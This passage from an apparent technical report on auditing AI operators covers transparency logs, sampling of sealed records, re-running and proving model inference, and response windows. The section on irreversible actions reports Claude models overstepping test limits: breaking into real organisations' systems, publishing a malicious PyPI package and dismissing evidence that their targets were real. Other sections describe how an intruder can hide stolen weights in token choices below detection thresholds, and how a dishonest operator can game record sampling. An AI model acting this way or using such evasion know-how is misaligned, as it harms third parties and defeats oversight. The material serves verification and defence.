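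The witnesses also have to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev reports that custodians it trusts hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but that one team, TrustFabric at Google, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. Fifteen devices that depend on one team offer less protection than fifteen separate organisations. The auditor and the public have to rely on the same set of witnesses. If they trust entirely different groups, the operator can present a split view without any witness colluding.

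For an agreement between rival states, each government could run a witness and reject any head that lacks both signatures. An operator would then have to corrupt both witnesses. The governments would also have to decide in advance what happens when one of them refuses to sign, since either could stop the sealing.

A witness that sees a log for the first time has no earlier head to compare with the new one. An operator could exploit this by rewriting its log and presenting it under a new name. 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposed format for agent logs, therefore does not count a witness's first signature as evidence that the log is unchanged.

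### Certificate Transparency and its 24-hour promise

Public logs have been used for website certificates for more than a decade. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers and certificate authorities needed a way to find wrongly issued certificates. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs.

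In the original design, a log returns a receipt immediately, before adding the certificate. The receipt contains a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay and conventionally set at 24 hours. This lets the authority issue the certificate without waiting. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can then use a wrongly issued certificate for up to the full merge delay before anyone can find it in the log.

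In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) reports that important logs have broken this promise several times. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses its deadline, which disrupts the authorities and websites that depend on it. Large logs had also become expensive. Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority where Aas works, was spending close to seven figures a year on cloud services for its logs.

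Newer logs add the certificate before returning the receipt. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* describes a design that collects submissions for one second, adds them to the log together and then sends the receipts. A submission takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Each receipt also includes the certificate's position in the log.

The rules have changed more slowly than the software. One participant in the discussion *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025) explained that Chrome still allows these newer logs a merge delay of up to one minute because a log could assign a certificate its position and publish the entry later. At first, Chrome required every certificate to have at least one receipt from an older log as a backup. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) wrote in *Discussion* on behalf of Chrome's team, proposing to drop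 that requirement. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026, and its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the newer kind as operating.

An AI operator has little reason to accept a log's promise to add an entry within 24 hours. An agent can wait a second before it deletes a database, and the receipt will then prove that the entry is already in the log. With the older design, the operator and a dishonest log could agree to leave the entry out, and it would not be overdue for up to a day.

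### The unnoticed certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs are useful only if somebody reads them, as Cloudflare learned in September 2025. The company's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for this address without permission. Fina said they were for internal tests and blamed an error in entering the addresses.

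The certificates were in public logs, but they went unnoticed for a year and a half:

- **18 February 2024:** Fina issues the first certificate.
- **26 August 2025:** Fina issues the last one.
- **1 September 2025:** Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a public forum.
- **2–3 September:** Two people report the problem to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudge both reports.
- **3 September, 10:59 UTC:** Cloudflare's team notices a report on a public mailing list.
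- **3 September, 21:27:** Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates.
- **4 September, 06:33:** Fina revokes the last of them.

The first certificate had been public for 561 days before the forum post, but the remaining certificates were revoked less than 20 hours after Cloudflare's team noticed the problem. Fina had already revoked nine certificates, some within minutes. Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, pointed out that three were still valid on 3 September. One of these dated from 24 May, so an attacker could have had more than three months to use it.

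To impersonate Cloudflare's service, an attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, control over a victim's network traffic and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but could not rule one out.

Cloudflare runs a public log and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, so it had the tools to notice. But its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review, so the company had not switched it on for all its own domains. An AI operator or regulator could easily make the same mistakes with millions of agent records. Someone has to be responsible for reading the log, and they need a list of what should be there and a filter that removes routine entries.

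Luck also played a part, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to appear in a public log. Fina could have left its certificates out of the log and they would still have worked. Certificate authorities are now closing this gap. DigiCert announced that it would log all its new public certificates from June 2026, including those not meant for browsers.

The logs did preserve the evidence. Once people started looking, they soon found other questionable certificates from Fina, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address registered to Oracle.

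### Public logs and standards for AI

Apple applied the same idea to AI in 2024 when it introduced Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Under the design, Apple publishes a hash of each version of the servers' software in a public append-only log. A device sends data only to a server that can attest that it is running one of the published versions. If the attestation is sound, Apple would find it hard to send one customer's requests to a secretly altered server. The log does not record what the AI did with a request, so it could not resolve a dispute about an agent's action.

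The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has published a more general framework called SCITT. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) define how an organisation can sign a statement and register it with a "transparency service", which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The framework was designed for supply chains, but a signed statement can also describe an agent's action.

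It became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. In August, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that a companion document specifying how software communicates with such a service had passed review and was awaiting final editing.

Standards for agent records are at a much earlier stage. Several individuals have submitted Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that lapse after about six months unless someone renews them:

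| Draft | What it proposes | Date | Expiry of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* | the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log | April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| *Agent Auditing Architecture* | SCITT combined with attestation of the machine that produced the record | May 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* | tamper-evident receipts for agents' actions | August 2026 | 16 February 2027 |

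*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes an independent custodian, which is the most important feature for keeping the sealed values out of the operator's control. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) puts more weight on tracking how an agent's permissions change over time and across organisations. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts the SCITT framework to individual actions.

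The IETF has not endorsed any of the three as a standard, and they have many competitors. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another draft, lists several earlier proposals for signed or linked records and says that none of the basic techniques is new. A company that wants to seal its agents' logs today can use established hashes, timestamps and witnesses, but it will probably have to change the record format later.

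The Agent Record is further along in practice. Its developers report that the registry they run serves more than 600 AI agents, publishes a new head every five minutes, and has witnesses sign each head. The sealing interval is therefore at most five minutes, and shorter where the registry has already issued a signed receipt.

Outside reviewers found serious errors in the software that checks these records. In two cases, it verified a signature with a key taken from the same file as the signature. A forger could have created a new key, signed an invented history and supplied both in one file. The remedy is to get at least one key, either the registry's or a witness's, through a separate channel.

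The developers then found another error themselves. For logs with more than about 4.3 billion records, an arithmetic mistake made it possible to forge proofs with little computation, even though the hash function was sound. They corrected the errors and now publish test cases for them. By August 2026, nobody outside the project had rebuilt the checker from its written specification. The project requires two independent teams to do so before it considers version 0.1 complete.

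## Checking a sample of the records

Once outsiders hold the sealed values, the operator can't rewrite its records unnoticed, but some records may have been false from the start. To find out, the verifier has to open records and test them. Re-running everything would take too much computing power, so it tests a random sample.

### Seal first, then choose

A check has four steps:

1. The operator seals all its records for a period, such as a day.
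2. The verifier chooses some of the sealed records in a way that the operator could not predict.
3. The operator produces the originals, with any keys and technical details needed to read and repeat them. A secured cluster confirms that they match the sealed values.
4. The cluster tests whether the records are true and whether the work they describe was allowed.

The sample is chosen after the records are sealed so that the operator cannot be honest about only the sampled records. For the same reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) requires that an adversary be unable to predict or influence the selection.

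A fixed formula can choose the records from the sealed values so that neither side picks them, but the operator can run the same formula. It can prepare a false record, see whether the formula would select it and, if so, change a detail and try again. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on GPT-2, a small language model, with its computation divided into chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If two of 25 chunks were false and the formula selected 20 of the 25, the operator would need about 30 attempts on average before the formula missed both false chunks, which would take less than half a second.

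The choice of which records to check should therefore depend on a random number generated only after the operator has sealed its records. The verifier can supply the number, or both sides can take it from a public source at a time they agreed in advance. The operator must also be limited to one set of sealed records per period. Otherwise it could seal many versions and later present one in which the sample misses the false records.

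The operator also has reason to want the records chosen at random, because a verifier who chose them could ask for the ones containing the most valuable secrets. A coin-flip protocol like the one in the network gateway would let both sides contribute to the random number that selects the records, without either controlling it.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of the records is false, the verifier picks k of them at random, and every false record fails its test. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record. The probability that all k picks do so is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

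P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If 0.1% are false, it takes 3,000 checks to reach 95.0%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | False share that a clean sample rules out with 95% confidence |
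|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. If 1% of the records are false, a random pick has a 1% chance of finding a false one whether the operator has ten thousand records or ten billion. If 100 of 10,000 records are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 95.3%, compared with 95.1% for an unlimited number of records, because the verifier does not pick the same record twice. The verifier therefore does not need more checks to detect the same share of false records when a fleet of chips grows a thousandfold.

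If the test recognises only a share d of false records, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^k. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that recognises only 1% of the cheating. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of catching it, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the cheating. Checking more records cannot reveal an operation that the operator never recorded.

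### Rare violations and targeted sampling

A fixed share of a large fleet's records is a large number of records, so an operator can do a good deal of forbidden work while staying below it. Suppose 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day and 1,000 of these requests belong to a forbidden project. The probability that 11,000 random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 17,000,000,000)^11,000 ≈ 0.065%

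That is roughly one chance in 1,500. Raising it to 95% would take about 51 million checks a day. This is only 0.3% of the requests, so about 600 chips could re-run all those checked. But the operator would have to hand over the text of 51 million customer requests every day, which would be much harder to accept than the cost of the chips.

The verifier can do far better by checking requests that are more likely to be forbidden. Suppose a screening program flags 90% of the forbidden requests and one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 forbidden requests and 1.7 million harmless ones. If the verifier spent its 11,000 checks on flagged requests, it would have a 99.7% chance of picking at least one forbidden request.

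However, somebody has to run the program on all 17 billion requests. If the operator runs it, the verifier could repeat the screening on a random sample, but the operator would need to falsify the results for only 1,000 requests, and the sample would almost certainly miss them. The screening therefore has to run somewhere the verifier can trust, such as a secured cluster inside the data centre. That would expose every customer's text to software the verifier relies on, even if nobody outside saw it.

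The verifier can use some clues without reading the text. It might look more closely at unusual times of day, unusually long answers, or particular groups of chips or customers named by a whistleblower. The operator should seal any labels it supplies, such as the customer or the declared purpose, before the verifier chooses which records to check. Labels can be false, so they are most useful when the verifier can compare them with other evidence.

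An operator that learns the criteria can move its forbidden work elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues study how an intruder could hide stolen data in a model's answers. They point out that a defender doesn't know in advance how the intruder will spread the data. It could be, for example, in all the answers to one user, in the first word of answers to many users or in everything one processor produces. A search designed for one pattern may miss the others.

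Part of the sample should therefore stay fully random. If the verifier in the example used 5,500 checks on flagged requests and 5,500 on requests drawn at random from the whole log, its chance of picking a forbidden one would still be about 95%. The random half would also have a 95% chance of including any kind of violation that affected at least 0.055% of requests, even a kind the screening program was not built to find.

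Targeting is simpler in a company's agent log because deletions, payments and changes to an agent's privileges are usually a small part of it. An auditor can check all of them and sample the rest.

### Running a computation again

To produce each token of an answer, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called the seed, determines the noise, so a verifier that knows the seed can recreate the noise.

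The verifier can give the model the question together with the recorded answer, and the model calculates the scores for all positions in one pass instead of generating the answer again token by token. The verifier then compares the recorded token at each position with the one that the scores and noise should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of this method at 3–10 times that of ordinary generation. The method also prevents a mismatch at one position from affecting the checks at later positions. If the verifier generated a new answer, one different token would change everything after it.

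Even with the same model, question and seed, two runs can give different results, because computers round after each calculation and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

On an AI chip, the order often depends on the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together), which changes with customer demand. It also depends on the type of chip and the software version. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, and the other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token uses.

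The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with the random noise switched off. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar problem with embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meanings of texts. Repeated runs on one machine were identical, but changing the batch size altered the numbers by about 0.0000001 in a precise format and by up to 0.03 in a compressed one. Even the smaller change would produce a completely different hash.

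A verifier can either tolerate small differences and look for larger or more frequent ones, or require the operator to record enough detail for an exact match.

### Tolerating small differences

Karvonen and colleagues take the tolerant approach. If the recorded token is the one the verifier expects, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, so a small difference adds little. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

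The experiment used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, which generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When the provider secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, which saves computing power, the method separated cheating from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Compression of only the model's working memory was harder to detect, requiring roughly 1,000–5,000 tokens.

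The method works best when the verifier uses the same kind of chip and software as the operator. When the researchers pooled honest results from different chips, the largest model's results varied enough to hide a small change in how randomly it chose its words. An operator allowed to use many kinds of hardware can therefore cheat more easily.

It also matters that the verifier checks ordinary traffic. A customer can already test a provider without a shared seed by sending requests with the noise switched off. But the provider could recognise those requests, answer them with the full model and use a cheaper one for everyone else.

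Rinberg and colleagues use the same scoring against an intruder who controls the machines that run a model and hides the model's weights in the choice of words. An isolated server re-runs a random part of the logged traffic and labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous. A token is dangerous if it is both an unlikely result of the recorded seed and outside the model's few highest-scoring choices. On a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200.

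The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a 500-token answer would contain at least one false alarm 99% of the time at a rate of 1%, and 5% of the time at 0.01%. At either rate, an operator could not treat a single flagged token as proof of theft.

Rinberg and colleagues had not specified when the verifier should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising one at the first dangerous token. This rule raised a false alarm in 98–100% of simulated streams of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because such an intruder used only high-scoring tokens, which the system labelled suspicious at most.

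Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatched token in 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model. Their rule gives more weight to mismatches that a near-tie can't explain and adds up the evidence over many answers. It keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1% if the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

This rule caught intruders who lacked the seed after a median of 6–14 answers. An intruder who has the seed can be more careful and alter only tokens that were almost tied. On one of the four models, the rule failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token in any stream of 250 answers. On a cluster that produces 200 million tokens per second, that leak rate would be about 6 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 15 days if the intruder controlled every answer. Longer monitoring might catch such a leak, but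 tolerating small differences leaves a usable channel.

### Making the results match exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that much of this apparent randomness comes from missing information. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact weights, in the format the operator used
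- the way the operator divided the model among several chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly during normal use, and recording it takes one extra number per step. If the software picks words at random, the operator must also record the random seed.

The exception was software that lets parallel parts of a chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this method only in some programs for models with compressed integer weights, and other programs for the same format gave exact results. An agreement could therefore prohibit the unpredictable programs without losing much.

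The verifier may not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The operator could seal a hash of one value from late in the computation that depends on nearly everything before it, and the verifier would try to reproduce that hash. A verifier that doesn't trust the machine doing the re-run can withhold the expected hash from it, so that the machine has to do the computation to produce the right hash.

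Imitating a chip's rounding is slow, but checking only a sample keeps the work manageable. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Three modern server processors running at full speed could re-run these requests in a day. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many processors, or about 30. If 0.1% of all records were false, checking this sample would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one.

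Operators can also use software that gives the same result at any batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report minimal overhead for theirs. The drawback is that requests an operator secretly adds to a batch then leave no trace in the declared answers. With ordinary software, they may change the rounding of the declared requests, so the re-run won't match.

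Cankaya's tests cover inference on NVIDIA chips. Training more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though fixed-order alternatives exist and developers of leading models already prefer them. The program that imitates chips doesn't yet handle models that send each token through only some of their parts, as most leading models do.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need to tolerate some differences, because providers use many kinds of chips and software. That is probably right for customers, who can't make a provider log every batch. But a law or an agreement between states could require this logging. Exact matching would then be better, because an operator could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

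### Why more samples cannot fix a bad threshold

Exact matching is not possible for many AI agents. The developer may update the model, a search may return new pages, and a company that rents a model usually can't obtain the seed. The verifier can still rerun a step and check whether the new answer means roughly the same as the recorded one, but it has to decide how much difference to accept.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI Workflows* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this on an agent that answers quiz questions with a language model, a search and an outside tool. The verifier re-runs the language model step several times and uses embeddings to measure how far each new answer is from the recorded one. It accepts the record if the median distance is at most 0.608, a threshold chosen to separate answers to the same question from answers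 to different ones.

The threshold worked well for that purpose. On new questions, it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that belonged to different questions. But when a dishonest operator recorded confident, false answers to the right questions, the verifier accepted 26 of 29 of these answers after one re-run and 27 after five. One false record reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. Its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, because both texts were about the same battles.

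More re-runs measure the distance more precisely but do not change it. If a false answer is typically 0.24 away and the verifier accepts anything up to 0.608, more re-runs only make the verifier more certain to accept the false answer.

Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each record, based on how much the five re-runs differed. If they were nearly identical, the recorded answer had to be very close to them. This caught 19 of the 29 false answers without rejecting any of the 15 honest records. The best single threshold that accepted all the honest records caught nine. Against an attacker who knew the rule and tried to beat it, the per-record thresholds caught 11 of 15. With only three re-runs, they rejected three of the 15 honest records, because three answers give a poor estimate of the normal variation.

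The experiment was small and used one set of questions, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The test's catch rate affects how many records a verifier has to check. If 1% of the records are false and the test catches 2 in 29 of them, the verifier must check about 4,300 records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, compared with about 460 if the test catches 19 in 29. If an operator learns to write false records that always pass the test, even checking every record would not find them.

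### Zero-knowledge proofs

To re-run a computation, the operator has to bring confidential data to a facility that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would make this unnecessary. The operator would use its data to calculate a proof that the declared model produced the declared result, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the data.

The operator first commits to the model's weights and the intermediate values of the computation. It then expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers. The verifier tests these equations with random challenges, which false values have almost no chance of passing. For example, a method called sumcheck can use 30 rounds to reduce a claim about a sum of a billion terms to a claim about a single random point.

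*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why these proofs take so much computing. AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of adjusting a model with 7 billion weights, the software handled about 2.9 terabytes of data in total.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. This was far too slow to prove every request, but 100 graphics processors could have produced almost 11,000 such proofs a day. If those proofs covered randomly chosen requests and were all valid, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the records were false.

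Proof systems have since become much faster. Xia and colleagues list one from the company Attestable that handles a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on a single chip. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, even though the model is more than twice as large. They warn that the figures in their survey are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and security levels. If the speed holds for prompts as well as answers, about 15 chips could prove 11,000 requests of 6,000 tokens each per day.

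### Proving only part of a computation

Other designs from 2026 save work by sampling within a single computation. Lim and Yong divided one run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, into 163 chunks and sealed the values passed between them. The operator then proved the first and last chunks, to tie the proof to the question and the answer, along with three chosen at random from the rest. This took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without needing the weights.

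If exactly one of the 161 inner chunks is false, three random picks find it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 separate audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it. The probabilities at the two levels of sampling multiply, so if 1% of requests each contain one false chunk, the verifier must audit about 16,000 requests to reach 95%, compared with 300 if each proof covers the whole computation. However, the verifier can ask for more chunks later, up to all of them, without a new seal, if the operator has kept the data.

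The system is also not zero-knowledge, so a proof might reveal something about the weights. The test used setup values that would let whoever generated them forge proofs. The proofs also apply to a version of the model converted to whole numbers. With a smaller model, the converted version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time, so an operator that serves the original to customers would be proving something about a noticeably different model. Running the converted 70-billion-weight model took roughly half a day, much longer than the proof.

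*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler check. The operator seals all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The verifier starts at a random part of the answer and traces a path back to the question, picking one value per layer and recalculating it from the values that feed into it. The verifier follows a path because a false result often differs from the true one only in the late layers, and a single check at a random place could easily land on an early value that looks correct.

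This reduces the operator's work from minutes to milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on models including Llama-2-7B, and it reliably detected the use of a substantially different model. It offers less protection against an operator that runs the right model and forges only part of the result, although all the forgeries the researchers tried failed. The verifier also sees the values it checks.

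In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor poses as a customer, sends ordinary-looking requests and then asks the provider to prove its answers. The proof measures how far the results are from those of an ideal calculation without rounding, so the provider can keep its usual software. The system reduces throughput by about 1%. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, which is plausible if it wants to save money by serving a cheaper model. But the auditor tests only its own requests, so it would miss a secret project run by the provider. To detect such a project, the verifier has to sample from sealed records of all the work.

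| Method | Largest model tested or listed | Reported effort | What a successful check supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | the whole pass was correct, with the data kept secret |
| Attestable's system | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | the committed model produced the answer, with the data kept secret |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks | the proved chunks were correct |
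| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | milliseconds | the operator did not use a substantially different model |

Sampled re-execution is still the more mature option for a state checking a rival, because it works with the models operators use and can produce an exact match. Full zero-knowledge proofs would be better if they could work with those models at the speeds now reported, because neither side would have to trust a shared facility with its secrets.

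### Whether the work was allowed

A re-run or a proof can show that a record is true, but the verifier still has to check whether the recorded work was allowed. For some rules this is a simple comparison, such as looking up whether a model is on an approved list or comparing the total computing power used for a training run with a limit. Rules about purpose require judgement. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack, and the verifier may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Screening software can sort the easy cases, but people will have to decide some of the others and agree beforehand on how.

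A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agreed screening program had examined a text and found nothing wrong. This would protect the customer's privacy, but the proof would still be valid if the program had made a mistake.

The verifier needs separate statistics for false records and forbidden requests. If 3,000 re-runs all match, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records are false. To estimate the share of forbidden requests, it also has to screen the content of those 3,000 records, and the estimate depends on how many violations the screening misses.

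For agents, even the first question often has only a partial answer. Alimoğlu's design records what an outside tool returned and reuses that value in the re-run. A match shows that the agent's answer is consistent with the recorded value, but the operator could have invented that value, so the auditor still needs outside records.

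## Setting the longest acceptable delay

Even a check that finds every false record is of little use if it comes after the harm has become permanent. Four intervals therefore have to fit inside the response window, the time in which a response can still prevent the lasting gain or harm:

sealing interval + verification delay + investigation + response < response window

The investigation begins when a record fails a check, and the response ends when somebody has stopped or offset the violation. The sum of the delays should use the longest ones the rules allow, not the averages, because an operator that knows the schedule can start a violation just after a check. If a system seals its records every minute and checks them within 30 days, and the investigation and response take another ten days, a violation can continue for about 40 days. That is acceptable for a response window of three months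 but far too slow for one of three days.

If the delays are too long, the parties can shorten them or lengthen the window. A company that keeps deleted data for 30 days, or a bank that holds large payments for a day, gives its checkers more time.

| Operation | What closes the window | Approximate window | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's irreversible action | the action takes effect | from nothing to a few hours | approval or an automatic block before the action |
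| Theft of model weights | a usable copy has left | days to years, depending on the leak rate | constant monitoring of traffic, with rapid re-execution |
| A forbidden training run | the model is ready to use | days to many months, depending on the number of chips | regular audits of sealed records and chip time |

### Irreversible actions and the 2026 intrusions

An agent that deletes a database with no backup leaves no response window. A later check can show who was responsible and help prevent a repeat, but it cannot recover the data. So the agent has to wait for approval or an automatic check before it acts. If the company can undo the action for a short time, a check within that time may be enough.

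Several intrusions by Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, show how long such actions can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a simulated company and find hidden text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

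In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, and the model had obtained login details that it used to enter a security company's database, so a daily check of the logs would have come too late.

The dates come from that account and from a fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September:

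- **January 2026:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside organisation's system.
- **April:** The earliest of three further incidents takes place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its models' attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Anthropic begins to review 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- **24 July:** It has identified three incidents.
- **27 July:** It notifies the affected organisations.
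- **30 July:** It publishes its findings.
- **August:** It comes across a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, and these reveal the January incident.

The earliest April incident therefore went undiscovered for between 85 and 114 days, and the January incident for at least six months. The search took about two days. Anthropic already had the records, but nobody had looked at them closely enough, as with the public certificates for 1.1.1.1. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

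The missed batch also shows that a completed review can leave violations undetected. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU AI Act's logging rules, the January records would have been gone before the August discovery.

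Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed their targets were simulated, and attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that the targets were real. METR's independent investigation was due to run for at least another eight weeks.

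Each test run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor could have interrupted it. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

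Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a search for accidental connections would not have prevented this incident. These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they come from organisations that looked for incidents and published what they found.

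### Theft of model weights

The window for a theft depends on the size of the model and how fast data can leave:

response window = model size ÷ leak rate

At Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case leak rate of 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model could leak in full in 2.3 days. A total delay of 40 days would be safe only if the leak rate stayed below 2.3 megabits per second, about one-seventeenth of the worst-case rate.

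The limit should be stricter, because a thief may not need the whole file. Compressing the weights to half their size halves the time available to detect the theft. Once a usable copy has left, the thief can duplicate it, and detecting the theft can do little more than help the operator close the leak before the next one.

If the operator of a forbidden training run can copy the finished model out of the data centre, detecting the run afterwards may be too late to prevent the model's use. The verifier therefore has to stop the run before the model is useful, or make sure the model can't leave the data centre.

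### How fast a training run reaches a limit

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023 required companies to report a model. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 for common AI calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs:

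100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day

The whole cluster would reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. With the 40-day delay from the earlier example, the operator could finish the run with 11 days left.

The longest acceptable delay depends considerably on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts of data-centre power with roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Several AI companies have announced one-gigawatt sites, and at that ratio each would have enough power for about a million H100s.

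| Share of the chips used for the run | 10-megawatt site (10,000 chips) | 100,000 chips | One-gigawatt site (1 million chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Half | 579 days | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| A tenth | about 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

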